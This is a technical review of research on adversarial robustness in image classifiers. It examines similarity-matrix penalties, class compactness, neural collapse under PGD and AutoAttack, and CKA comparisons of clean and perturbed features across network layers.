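Here $X'$ is the perturbed batch and $Y$ its true labels. The researchers compute the matrices after the last residual block, using batches of 128 images (8,128 different pairs). They train for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, and make the perturbed images with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255.

The penalty is smallest when the two matrices are equal, whether both are compact or both are diffuse. The formula therefore allows the network to lower the penalty by making its clean matrix more diffuse, and only the ordinary classification loss favours separate classes. The method tests consistency between clean and perturbed images, and it is informative about compactness only if the clean matrix stays compact during training. Liu and colleagues' plots come from networks trained without the penalty,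 so they don't show whether the clean matrix stays compact when the penalty is used.

The penalty also uses clean images, which Mądry's method leaves out. Any improvement over that method might therefore come from linking the clean and adversarial versions of each image in some way, rather than from the matrix. TRADES and ALP already link the two versions through the network's outputs, so improvements over them are better evidence that the matrix helps.

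### Results under AutoAttack

Liu and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly under AutoAttack, before and after they added the penalty.

| Network and images | Mądry's training | TRADES | ALP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 46.77 → 47.55 | 48.30 → 49.39 | 47.42 → 48.18 |
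| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 48.87 → 49.46 | 51.60 → 51.75 | 48.17 → 48.77 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 22.39 → 23.65 | 23.10 → 24.55 | 21.10 → 22.84 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 24.24 → 24.96 | 26.78 → 27.38 | 23.83 → 24.11 |

All twelve comparisons favour the penalty. If the penalty had no effect and chance decided each comparison, the probability of this result would be 1 in 4,096. The improvements over TRADES and ALP also make it less likely that the penalty works only by using clean images. But the gains are small, and in all six cases the larger network gains less than ResNet-18.

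Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. A second training run with different random starting weights would give a somewhat different accuracy, and without repeats the size of that variation is unknown. The test set adds further uncertainty. It has 10,000 images, so an increase of 0.78 points is 78 images. The standard error of an accuracy near 47% is about half a point, though it may be smaller for the difference between two networks tested on the same images.

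The figures in the table also come from the best checkpoint of each run. Liu and colleagues chose the version of the network with the highest accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set under a ten-step PGD attack, so they used the same test images to select the network and to evaluate it. Both sides of each comparison share this advantage. At the last checkpoint of each run, which was not selected this way, the penalty improved ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 1.29 points over Mądry's training, 0.50 over TRADES and 1.40 over ALP.

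Other changes to training improve robust accuracy much more. In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench was 73.71%, from a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. A modified version of that network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification reduced this to 73.10%. These networks are far larger than ResNet-18. A fairer comparison is the best small network on the list, a closely related PreActResNet-18, which reached 58.50% with 100 million synthetic images, nine points above TRADES with the penalty. An ordinary ResNet-18 reached 52.48% with a better strategy for augmenting the training images.

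Liu and colleagues tested the matrix penalty in combination with adversarial weight perturbation, a method that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. Weight perturbation alone raised ResNet-18's score from 46.77% to 49.12%, and adding the penalty raised it to 50.18%. The penalty therefore seems to contribute something that weight perturbation does not, though the gain from adding it was less than half as large.

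### Where the penalty did not help

Liu and colleagues also varied the penalty, with Mądry's training on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. They moved it to earlier residual blocks, and they replaced the exponential of each difference by its absolute value or its square. These are the accuracies at the best checkpoint:

| Penalty | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.99 | 46.77 |
| Exponential, after block 1 | 49.40 | 45.91 |
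| Exponential, after block 2 | 50.24 | 46.52 |
| Exponential, after block 3 | 50.71 | 46.36 |
| Exponential, after block 4 | 50.99 | 47.55 |
| Absolute difference | 50.25 | 46.63 |
| Squared difference | 50.43 | 47.01 |

Five of the six versions are more accurate than plain adversarial training under PGD, but only two are under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. The versions at blocks 2 and 3 and the one using the absolute difference gain accuracy under PGD but lose it under AutoAttack. Part of the penalty's benefit may therefore be specific to PGD, which Liu and colleagues also used for training and for choosing the checkpoint.

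They suggest that matrices matched at an early block may not match in later ones. This is plausible, since later layers can amplify small differences. It explains why an early penalty might have little effect, but not why it would leave the network below the baseline.

The absolute-difference penalty is the most informative case because its formula is identical to DS. Liu and colleagues had found that batches with a lower DS lose less accuracy, but when they trained a network to lower DS directly, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.14 points below that of plain adversarial training. If a large matrix difference were itself a major cause of errors, this version should have worked about as well as any other.

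The exponential version is also similar to the absolute-value version. It pushes the network about 10% harder to reduce a difference of 0.1, and about 35% harder to reduce a difference of 0.3. The constant 1 that the exponential adds to every entry has no effect on training. Yet the two versions' results differ by 0.92 points, more than the 0.78 points between the exponential version and no penalty at all. Either robustness depends heavily on the few pairs with very large differences, or training runs vary enough to produce gaps of this size by chance.

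Results at the last checkpoint suggest that the order of the absolute and squared differences is due to chance, because it is the reverse of their order at the best checkpoint. At the last checkpoint, the absolute difference beats plain adversarial training by 0.53 points under AutoAttack, while the squared difference falls 0.19 points short of it. The exponential version stays ahead at both checkpoints. Repeating each version with, say, five different starting weights would show whether the order is due to chance, but no independent group appears to have published such a replication.

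### The penalty with standard training

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues combine the penalty with standard training. The resulting network classified 50.12% of images correctly under PGD, slightly more than their adversarially trained network. Without the penalty, a network with standard training typically gets almost none right.

"Standard training" is a loose description here, because the penalty contains the perturbed matrix $M'$, and computing it requires perturbed images throughout training. The network probably learned labels from clean images and used perturbed images only for the penalty. It would then have learned how the perturbed images should relate to one another without learning their labels. If that network is truly robust, consistent relations are almost enough by themselves to produce robustness, and this would be the paper's strongest evidence that they play a causal role.

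Matching matrices is surprisingly enough, since perturbed images can swap places across the boundary without changing the matrix, as in the four-image example. PGD is unlikely to produce such a swap, so the penalty may in effect tie each perturbed image to its own original. The high accuracy could also mean that PGD failed to find perturbations that would fool the network. AutoAttack would help distinguish these explanations, but Liu and colleagues give no AutoAttack figure for this network.

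Earlier defences that shape the hidden features give reason for caution. On RobustBench, a 2019 defence that restricts the network's hidden space labels 89.16% of clean images correctly, but only 0.28% under AutoAttack. ClusTR, a 2020 defence that trains for clustering, falls from 91.03% to 0.00%. A defence based on metric learning, which trains a network on the distances between features, scored 47.41% under AutoAttack, against 44.04% for Mądry's original network of the same architecture.

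### Pulling each class together

Bui, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness*, had tried a more direct approach. Where Liu and colleagues' penalty compares two matrices and ignores labels, theirs acts on distances between features and uses the labels to pull each class together. It has two main parts:

$$L_{\mathrm{local}} = \mathrm{mean}\,\|h(x)-h(x')\|, \qquad L_{\mathrm{global}} = \mathrm{mean}\; w_{ij}\,\|h(x_i)-h(x_j)\|,$$

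where $h$ stands for the features at the chosen layer. The local term is the distance between a clean image and its own perturbed version. The global term runs over pairs of images, with a weight $w_{ij}$ of 1 for a pair from the same class and about −0.01 for a pair from different classes. Minimising it therefore draws classes together internally and pushes them apart from each other. With ten balanced classes there are nine times as many different-class pairs, so at equal distances the pull is still about eleven times stronger than the push.

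The local term penalizes a failure that the matrix penalty does not. If the perturbed images of two classes swapped positions, the matrix penalty would be at its minimum, but the local term would be large because every image would be far from its original.

Bui and colleagues added the terms one at a time on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained with a budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and tested at 0.325 with a 40-step PGD attack. Plain adversarial training classified 88.1% of the attacked images correctly. Adding the local term raised this to 91.43%, the global term to 94.52%, and further terms that encourage smooth and confident outputs to 94.96%. Accuracy on clean images stayed above 99% throughout. In this test, pulling each class together seems to improve accuracy beyond what keeping each perturbed image near its original achieves,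 although the attack was PGD and its budget was larger than the one used in training.

The benefit is less clear on CIFAR-10, where Bui and colleagues compared only the full method with its baselines. The method raised accuracy under PGD from 33.12% to 37.67% with a small convolutional network, but only from 44.08% to 44.72% with a ResNet. Against a stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn, the ResNet's accuracy rose from 41.20% to 41.43%. The improvement over TRADES on the ResNet was larger, from 37.52% to 40.17%, but that baseline was weak. The original TRADES network scores 53.08% on RobustBench under AutoAttack, a harder test. Bui and colleagues, who did not use AutoAttack, attribute the difference to architecture and tuning. Because the full method also includes a smoothness term very similar to the one in TRADES, the CIFAR-10 results can't isolate the effect of compactness.

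They also tried different layers of the small network. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied only between 36.46% and 37.31%, with the earliest layer lowest. Liu and colleagues also got their worst result at the earliest block, but the spread here is less than one point in single runs, which is weak evidence.

Bui and colleagues' plots of the MNIST features are harder to reconcile with their explanation. They used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors on a plane so that near neighbours stay near. After plain adversarial training, the successful adversarial examples were scattered among the clean images. After training with the compactness terms, they formed groups separate from the clean images of every class. So did failed attacks, which the network still labelled correctly. The local term should have brought perturbed images closer to their originals, so one would expect at least the failed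 attacks to lie among the clean images.

Part of this separation may come from t-SNE, which does not preserve distances between separate groups, so a small but consistent shift away from the clean images could look like a wide gap. Bui and colleagues see the separation as useful because it could help detect adversarial examples. The perturbed features became more tightly grouped and the network became more robust, even though the clean and perturbed images stayed separate.

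### Copying relations from a standardly trained network

The closest successor to Liu and colleagues' method takes its target from a different network. *Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2023) aims to recover the accuracy on clean images that is lost in robust training. It trains a standard network alongside the robust one and adds a loss that makes the relations among perturbed images in the robust network resemble those among clean images in the standard network, which separates the classes better.

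With Mądry's adversarial training on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.95% to 50.89% and clean accuracy from 86.69% to 88.85%. Those gains are larger than Liu and colleagues', but they also come from a single random seed. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 24.81% to 25.81%.

The results depended considerably on how the relations entered the loss. When Mi and colleagues copied the cosine similarities directly on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 60.44% to 64.00%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 24.81% to 24.92%. Their own method first turns the cosines into probabilities that one image is a neighbour of another. This keeps the relative closeness of the images but drops the exact values, which they argue differ too much between a standard and a robust network to copy.

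Direct copying shows that a network can come closer to a compact set of cosines, and label clean images more accurately, while gaining almost no accuracy under attack. It does not replicate Liu and colleagues' penalty, which avoids the mismatch by comparing a network with itself. Mi and colleagues also tried a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 25.76%, almost as much as their own method did, but lowered clean accuracy to 57.18%.

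### Robust networks with less separate classes

Having compact classes on clean images does not by itself make a network robust. Mi and colleagues found that a network with more compact classes was easier to attack. They labelled each CIFAR-10 test image by a vote among the 30 training images with the nearest features, which works well only if classes form distinct groups. The vote was 94.94% accurate for a standardly trained network and 86.51% accurate for an adversarially trained one, yet the standard network had an accuracy of zero under attack. Within TRADES, putting more weight on robustness made the groups less distinct. Su and colleagues found that TRADES also produces robust networks without neural collapse, the state in which each class's features shrink to a point.

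Comparisons between differently trained networks are weakened because training changes much besides the grouping. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) instead followed a single network through adversarial training. Accuracy on attacked test images first rises and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising, a pattern known as robust overfitting. They examined how much the classes share features at each stage.

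For every attacked test image, they multiplied each penultimate feature by its weight for the true class, giving a vector of the contributions that make up the class score. They averaged the vectors within each class, computed the cosines between the ten averages, and added up the positive cosines between different classes. The largest possible sum is 90, and a higher value means classes rely more on the same features.

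| Stage of training at 8/255 | Shared-feature score | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Most robust checkpoint | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| Last checkpoint | 9.0 | 42.5% |

The network was most robust when its classes overlapped most. As it overfitted, the average cosine similarity between two classes fell from about 0.28 to 0.10, and accuracy under attack also fell. Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern with larger attack budgets, on CIFAR-100, and in a transformer. Standardly trained networks also had lower scores, though Wei and colleagues had to compute those on clean images.

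Their explanation is that a shared feature still helps to rule out other classes. Wheels, for example, distinguish automobiles and trucks from birds, though not from each other. Training penalises any score given to a wrong class, so once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by replacing shared features with ones specific to a single class.

A simple model with three classes makes the benefit precise. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. Any feature present in an image has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the attacker can shift each feature by $\epsilon$. The network gives weight $w_1$ to a class's own feature and $w_2$ to the shared ones. Consider the margin by which the true class beats a particular rival under the worst attack. Its mean divided by its standard deviation is

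$$\frac{w_1+w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}}\cdot\frac{\mu-2\epsilon}{\sigma}.$$

The first factor rises from 1 when $w_2=0$ to $\sqrt{2}$ when $w_2=w_1$, because the network then combines two noisy clues instead of relying on one. But Wei and colleagues prove that training sets $w_2$ to zero once the budget is large enough. The training loss counts only the strongest rival, against which the shared clue is weakest.

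Unlike a within-between gap, their score includes the final layer's weights, so it measures the features as the classifier uses them. It also averages over each class first, so it can't show whether images within a class are tightly grouped. The evidence therefore counts against aiming for low similarity between classes, but leaves open whether keeping each class tight helps. It also doesn't prove causation, because a network that overfits memorises its training images, which could reduce both the overlap between classes and the robustness.

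In *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, Singh (2025) takes the opposite view, calling overlap between classes a key cause of adversarial vulnerability. The method finds the nearest images from other classes for each perturbed image and removes the component of its features that points towards them. For a truck whose nearest neighbours are automobiles, that component could well represent the wheels. If Wei and colleagues are right, removing it should make the truck harder to tell from a bird.

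## Checking whether perturbed images regroup around the wrong class

When an attack makes the diagonal blocks of a similarity matrix fainter, the perturbed images may have scattered or joined the clusters of other classes. Sorting by the assigned label can distinguish the two, as it did in the four-image example. Su and colleagues ran this check on real networks trained to the point of neural collapse, where the clean training images of each class almost coincide. This makes it easier to see where a perturbed image has gone.

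### Neural collapse and its four measures

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, first described neural collapse after training 480 networks on seven image datasets. A large network usually labels all its training images correctly well before training ends. After that point the loss keeps falling, and the penultimate features become steadily more regular. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean feature vector of class $c$, measured from the mean of all images. Four things happen:

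1. The images of each class converge on their class mean. The measure is $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\Sigma_W)$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of images around their own class means and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which here acts as division. The result is the spread within classes relative to the separation between them, and it is zero when every image sits on its class mean.
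2. The class means become equally long, and every pair of them forms the same angle, the largest that all pairs can share. Su and colleagues measure the standard deviation of the lengths and the average deviation of the cosines from their ideal value.
3. The final layer's weight vector for each class comes to point in the same direction as the class mean.
4. The network's label becomes the class whose mean is nearest. The measure is the share of images for which the two differ.

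The ideal angle follows from centring. With $C$ balanced classes, the centred means add up to zero. If they all have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine, the squared length of their sum is

$$0 = C + C(C-1)\cos\theta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \cos\theta = -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

The angle is about 96 degrees for ten classes and just under 91 degrees for 100. The class means then form the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle.

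Papyan and colleagues also claimed that collapse is associated with greater robustness. They applied DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, to 100 test images for each of 21 combinations of network and dataset. The perturbation needed, relative to the image's norm, grew as training continued past zero error. The median improvement was 0.0252 and the mean was 0.2452, so a few combinations account for most of the average.

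The geometry makes the claim plausible. If each class mean of a ten-class network lies at distance $r$ from the centre, a collapsed image has to move $0.75r$ to reach the boundary with another class. But that distance is in feature space. The pixel change needed to cover it depends on how strongly the earlier layers stretch small differences, which none of the four measures accounts for.

### Noise and attacks of the same size

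Su and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG11, an older convolutional network without a ResNet's shortcut connections, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained for 400 epochs and repeated each run three times. They also included ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with images 160 pixels across. At each stage, they generated new perturbations against the network's current weights, with an attack budget of 8/255.

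In networks with standard training, random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations hardly changed the four measures. The adversarial perturbations reduced accuracy to zero and destroyed both the tight clusters and the regular angles when images were grouped by true class, so the size of the pixel change alone can't explain the damage. Attacks with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 did less harm, and the measures worsened steadily as the budget grew.

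Regrouping the images around wrong classes could produce the same result as scattering them. Suppose, in an ideally collapsed network with ten classes, that the attack moves the images of each class exactly onto the nine other class means, in equal numbers. The nine means add up to $-\mu_c$, so the perturbed images of class $c$ have the mean $-\mu_c/9$, close to the centre. Two images from the same true class now have an average cosine of 0.012, and two from different classes average −0.001. The within-between gap falls from 1.11 to 0.014, and the first collapse measure rises from 0 to 720, even though every image still sits exactly on a class mean.

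### Sorting by the label the network assigns

Su and colleagues therefore regrouped the perturbed images by the label the network gave them. The four measures assume balanced classes, and an untargeted attack does not keep the classes balanced. Su and colleagues instead took the mean of all perturbed images with a given label, subtracted the clean overall mean from it and from the clean mean of the same class, and compared the directions of the two results.

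The angles were generally small on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Su and colleagues note that 0.2 radians is only about 11 degrees, compared with 96 degrees between two clean classes. The lengths of the perturbed means varied from class to class. The attack moves images from their own cluster towards the cluster of the class they are mistaken for, which Su and colleagues call "cluster leaping".

An untargeted attack doesn't have to do this, because its only aim is to raise the loss for the true label. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the penultimate features is

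$$\nabla_h L = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_c,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. Once a single wrong class $k$ has nearly all the probability, this becomes $w_k - w_c$. In a collapsed network, that direction runs along the straight line from the mean of class $c$ to the mean of class $k$.

The gradient explains why the features might move toward one class, but not why they would stop at its mean. The label changes at the halfway point, where the features are still 48 degrees from the mean of class $k$. The loss keeps rising after the features pass that mean, and the angle widens again towards 42 degrees. PGD changes the features only indirectly, through the pixels, so it may also push them off the line. The ten weight vectors of a collapsed network span only nine of the 512 dimensions, so movement in the other 503 doesn't affect any class score.

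However, averaging over images weakens the evidence from the angles, because the angle between means can be small even when the individual images have barely crossed the boundary. Suppose the attack stopped every image exactly on the boundary, halfway between its own class mean and the mean $\mu_k$ of class $k$, and that equal numbers came from each of the nine other classes. The contributions of the source classes would largely cancel, and the average would be $0.44\mu_k$. It would point in exactly the same direction as $\mu_k$, even though each image was 48 degrees away from it. Only the average's shorter length would distinguish these images from ones that had moved all the way to $\mu_k$.

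### The circular targeted attack

The circular attack, which perturbs each class towards the next, gives stronger evidence. It keeps the labels balanced, so all four measures apply. It also removes the averaging problem, because all the images that receive a given label come from the same source class. If the attack moved these images only as far as the boundary, their mean would be 48 degrees from the target.

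The attack succeeded on every image. When the perturbed images were grouped by assigned label, the group means formed nearly the ideal angles with one another and pointed in almost the same directions as the classifier's weights and the clean class means. The lengths of these means remained unequal on CIFAR-10, and the spread within each group did not shrink to zero the way it does for clean images. Su and colleagues write in their introduction that perturbed images land "almost exactly" on the target's class mean, but their results support this only for the direction of each group's mean.

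Individual images could still lie far from that direction. If 5,000 images each deviated from the target mean by 60 degrees, all in unrelated directions, their average would deviate by only about 1.4 degrees, because the components perpendicular to the mean would nearly cancel. The average cosine between two of the images would be only 0.25. The distribution of angles between individual images and the target mean would show how tight the new clusters are.

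### Two meanings of "diffuse"

A matrix that looks diffuse when sorted by true class can therefore describe two quite different situations. In one, the images lie between the classes and belong to no cluster. In the other, they have joined clusters that the sorting cuts apart. Plotting the same matrix in both orders narrows down the possibilities:

| Sorted by true class | Sorted by assigned label | Likely arrangement |
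|---|---|---|
| Faint | Bright | Images have joined the clusters of other classes |
| Faint | Faint | Images have scattered, or the classes have moved closer together |
| Bright | Bright | Few labels have changed, or whole classes have moved together |
| Bright | Faint | Images are still near their own class, but their labels vary |

Accuracy under attack distinguishes the two possibilities in the third row, because it falls to zero when whole classes move together, as in the circular attack. In the ideal geometry, the gap by true class stays at 1.11 under that attack but falls to 0.014 under an untargeted attack that spreads the images evenly over the other clusters. Both attacks move every image to a wrong cluster, so the gap by true class depends heavily on the type of attack.

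Sorting by assigned label introduces its own bias. The network derives the label from the features, so images with the same label must have somewhat similar features, even if the attack has scattered them at random. The effect is larger in fewer dimensions. If the features pointed in random directions within the nine dimensions that ten collapsed class means span, sorting by assigned label would still produce a gap of about 0.34. Across all 512 dimensions, the gap would be below 0.01. A gap of 0.3 is therefore weak evidence of regrouping, while a gap near 1.11 is strong evidence.

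Liu and colleagues sorted their matrices only by true class, so we can't tell from their plots how much of the faintness comes from regrouping. The results for standardly trained networks suggest that some of it comes from regrouping, but Liu and colleagues used robust networks, and Su and colleagues got different results for those.

### Clusters that loosen without changing sides

Su and colleagues continued adversarial training until the networks correctly labelled every clean and perturbed training image. The true and assigned labels were then identical, so sorting by either gave the same result. Neural collapse occurred here too. The clean and perturbed images formed two simplices, which came to coincide as the angle between corresponding class means fell towards zero. Labelling each image by the nearest class mean also worked under attack.

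The perturbed images were still more spread out around the class means than the clean ones, although none were misclassified. The earlier explanation, that misclassified images dim the blocks of a matrix sorted by true class, therefore can't apply here. This result agrees with Liu and colleagues' observation that clean images form tighter groups, and it shows that regrouping around the wrong class can't be the whole reason they do.

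During training, the angle between clean and perturbed means first grew, then shrank as the two aligned. Su and colleagues explain that a network early in training is inaccurate even on clean images and has no distinct clusters for an attack to disrupt. As clusters form, attacks begin to move images between them, and further training then brings the perturbed images back. They also tested networks trained with budgets between 2/255 and 8/255 on perturbations of 8/255. The larger the training budget, the closer the perturbed images came to collapse.

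Networks trained with TRADES can be robust without forming two coinciding simplices. Su and colleagues trained networks with it until both parts of the loss were close to zero, and found no collapse in either the clean or the perturbed images. The measures of collapse were roughly ten times larger than after adversarial training, and the class means did not approach the ideal angles. They found the same on CIFAR-100 and when the attack limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

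Collapse is thus not necessary for robustness. It isn't sufficient either, because networks with standard training show it on their clean training images but fail under attack. *CÆNL* (2026), a study of training methods that control the shape of the features, accordingly treats robustness as a separate question from whether clean images have compact features.

Two recent methods nonetheless try to make networks robust by choosing how their features are arranged. *3D-ANC* (2025) induces equal angles between class means to protect networks that classify three-dimensional point clouds. *CCAR* (2026) argues against the simplex because it spreads information about every class over all dimensions. It instead gives each class its own block of features, separated by nearly silent regions meant to absorb perturbations. The results of Su and colleagues concern arrangements that arise without such intervention,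 so they don't rule out either method. But they do mean that finding a particular arrangement can't replace testing the network under strong attacks.

### Class means at the early layers

Class means can serve as a simple classifier at any layer, unlike the final layer's weights, which exist only at the end of the network. Su and colleagues averaged the features of the clean training images in each class after every block, then gave each perturbed image the label of the nearest mean.

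In networks with standard training, classifying with the means at the early layers gave the correct label for about 40% of the adversarial examples, in both the training and test sets. Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%, and the complete network classified none of the attacked training images correctly. The spread within classes was also about the same for clean and perturbed images at the early layers, and differed only at later ones. The regrouping therefore seems to happen mostly in the later layers.

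This accuracy was even higher than that of the same simple classifier in an adversarially trained network. Su and colleagues warn against comparing the two accuracies directly. Each network faced perturbations made specifically for it, so the two classifiers did not label the same images.

In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed up the result by attacking the CIFAR-10 test images with AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. They then compared each image with the class means by cosine similarity. In deeper layers, the perturbed features moved further from the correct class and closer to a wrong one. In a ResNet-20, each of three middle layers labelled more than 35% of the attacked images correctly.

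They then built a classifier that lets these three layers vote whenever an image looks adversarial, and otherwise keeps the network's own label:

| Network and method | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, full network | 92.03% | 4.91% |
| ResNet-20, vote of middle layers | 82.77% | 44.17% |
| ResNet-18, full network | 92.24% | 4.90% |
| ResNet-18, vote of middle layers | 80.01% | 46.10% |

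Sun and colleagues had trained the ResNet-20 so that its last few layers showed strong clustering. The ResNet-18 had no such clustering, yet the vote worked slightly better on it. Clustering in the later layers therefore doesn't seem to explain why the middle layers preserve the correct class.

Sun and colleagues conclude that standard networks have inherent robustness, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The attack targeted only the final output, not the middle layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of a ResNet-152 and attacked these classifiers directly. Accuracy at the attacked layer fell to zero. An attacker who knew about the vote could presumably do the same to the layers used in it. Sun and colleagues also chose those layers by their accuracy under attack, which favours their method.

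Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defence that combines the predictions of intermediate layers with copies of the image at several resolutions. They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, on a sample of 128 test images. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) later found that the defence was less robust than reported. The original test had suffered from gradient masking, in which damaging perturbations exist but the gradients give an attack little help in finding them. The 40% figure is best read as a measure of where one kind of attack has its effect, not of how accurate an early layer would remain against a determined attacker.

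Clean and perturbed images may still differ at the early layers, although Su and colleagues call them "indistinguishable" from that viewpoint. At 40% accuracy, most perturbed images are nearest to the wrong class mean, and without the accuracy for clean images it is unclear how much of this the attack caused. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compared the full distributions of the features and found substantial differences at every level. The two results are compatible because features can change in many directions without moving closer to a different class mean.

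### Test images and larger datasets

Most of the evidence for regrouping comes from training images, where the clean clusters are tightest. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that the features of training images collapsed while those of test images did not. In some of their experiments with VGG networks, even the features of training images stayed noticeably spread out. This matters because Su and colleagues used VGG11 as one of their two networks.

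Hui and colleagues define two kinds of collapse on test images. In strong collapse, every new image lands on the mean of its correct class. In weak collapse, every new image lands on some class mean, which may be the wrong one. They argue that strong collapse is practically impossible because their definition requires it for training sets of any size, so even a network trained on only ten images would have to place every new image in the right cluster. Weak collapse is conceivable, but they did not observe it either.

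Sorting the similarity matrix of perturbed images by true class tests whether the images have stayed in the right cluster, and sorting it by the label the network assigned tests whether they are in any cluster. Clusters of clean test images are loose, so some images lie between classes before any attack, and the matrix for the clean versions of the same images shows how many.

After 400 epochs, the robust networks of Su and colleagues labelled fewer than 40% of the attacked test images correctly, and the perturbed images formed no simplex. Su and colleagues acknowledge that errors alone could produce that result, because the measures group images by true class. They don't repeat the grouping by assigned label for these images, so it is unknown whether the test images that a robust network gets wrong form tight clusters under their new labels. We would need to know this to interpret the matrices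 of Liu and colleagues.

*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) instead matched each attacked test image to the training image with the nearest features. It concluded that neither standard nor adversarial training, including TRADES, produces features that generalise well enough to keep the classes apart. This is further evidence that a clear separation between classes in the training images doesn't reliably mean new images will be separated too.

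Collapse also weakens as the task becomes harder. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that Papyan and colleagues originally measured a ratio of within-class to between-class spread of about 0.0001 on MNIST, but more than 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet. A ratio above 1 means that images differ more within a class than the class means differ from one another. An attack could still move images towards a wrong class in such a network, but they would have no compact cluster to join.

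Su and colleagues also trained for 400 epochs, which made the clusters unusually distinct, so the angles they measured may not carry over to networks with ordinary training. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) measured the spread within classes in a ResNet-50 on two photograph datasets, one of birds and one of celebrities' faces, and in a language model on two text datasets. It found no strong evidence of collapse, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

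## Finding the layer at which clean and perturbed images diverge

Su and colleagues' class means suggest that attacks on standardly trained networks move images into the wrong clusters mostly in the later layers. But class means show a change only when an image moves closer to a different class. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the entire clean and perturbed similarity matrices and needs no labels. Researchers can calculate it at every layer, including early ones that have no clusters, and plot the scores against depth.

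### CKA as a cosine between two matrices

Let $X$ hold one layer's features for $n$ clean images, with one row per image, and let $X'$ hold the features of the perturbed copies in the same order. After subtracting each column's mean, the products $K = XX^{\top}$ and $K' = X'X'^{\top}$ are centred similarity matrices with dot products in place of cosines. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,X') = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K'^{\,2}_{ij}}} = \frac{\|X'^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|X'^{\top}X'\|_F}.$$

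The first form is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, each listing the $n^2$ entries of one matrix. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) likewise describes linear CKA as the cosine of two centred kernels, where "kernel" is another word for a similarity matrix. Centring makes the entries of each matrix sum to zero, so CKA is also the ordinary correlation between corresponding entries. The numerator of the second form is a squared length, which can't be negative, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

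A CKA score of 1 means one matrix is a multiple of the other. Suppose an attack moved every image a third of the way towards the batch mean. The classes would lie closer together, and a matrix of uncentred cosines could look more diffuse, but CKA would still be 1. It measures whether the pattern of similarities has changed, not which matrix is more compact.

CKA also weights pairs of images differently from the matrix difference DS, which mostly reflects pairs from different classes. CKA multiplies entries together, so large entries dominate. Cianfarani and colleagues split the numerator into same-class and different-class pairs and found that same-class pairs contribute a very large share that grows with depth. In an ideal collapsed network with ten classes and two equal matrices, same-class pairs make up a tenth of the entries but account for 90% of the numerator.

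### Running the comparison at every layer

Researchers prepare the clean and perturbed copies of a batch as they would for a similarity matrix, but record the output of every layer. At each layer, they centre the two sets of features and calculate CKA between them. They then average the scores over many batches and plot them against layer position to produce a curve called a depth profile. A fuller version compares the clean features at each layer with the perturbed features at every layer, producing a heat map with the depth profile along its diagonal.

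Small batches inflate the CKA score. Each diagonal entry compares an image with itself, so it is large in both matrices even when the two sets of features are unrelated. Two unrelated sets of $p$ random features score about $p/(p+n)$ on $n$ images, which for 512 features is 0.80 with 128 images but 0.05 with 10,000. Early convolutional layers produce many more values than late ones, so this bias alone could make early layers look less affected by the perturbation. Cianfarani and colleagues used an estimator that corrects for it, with batches of 1,024 images and three passes over the dataset. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable across repeated samples of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 1,000 classes.

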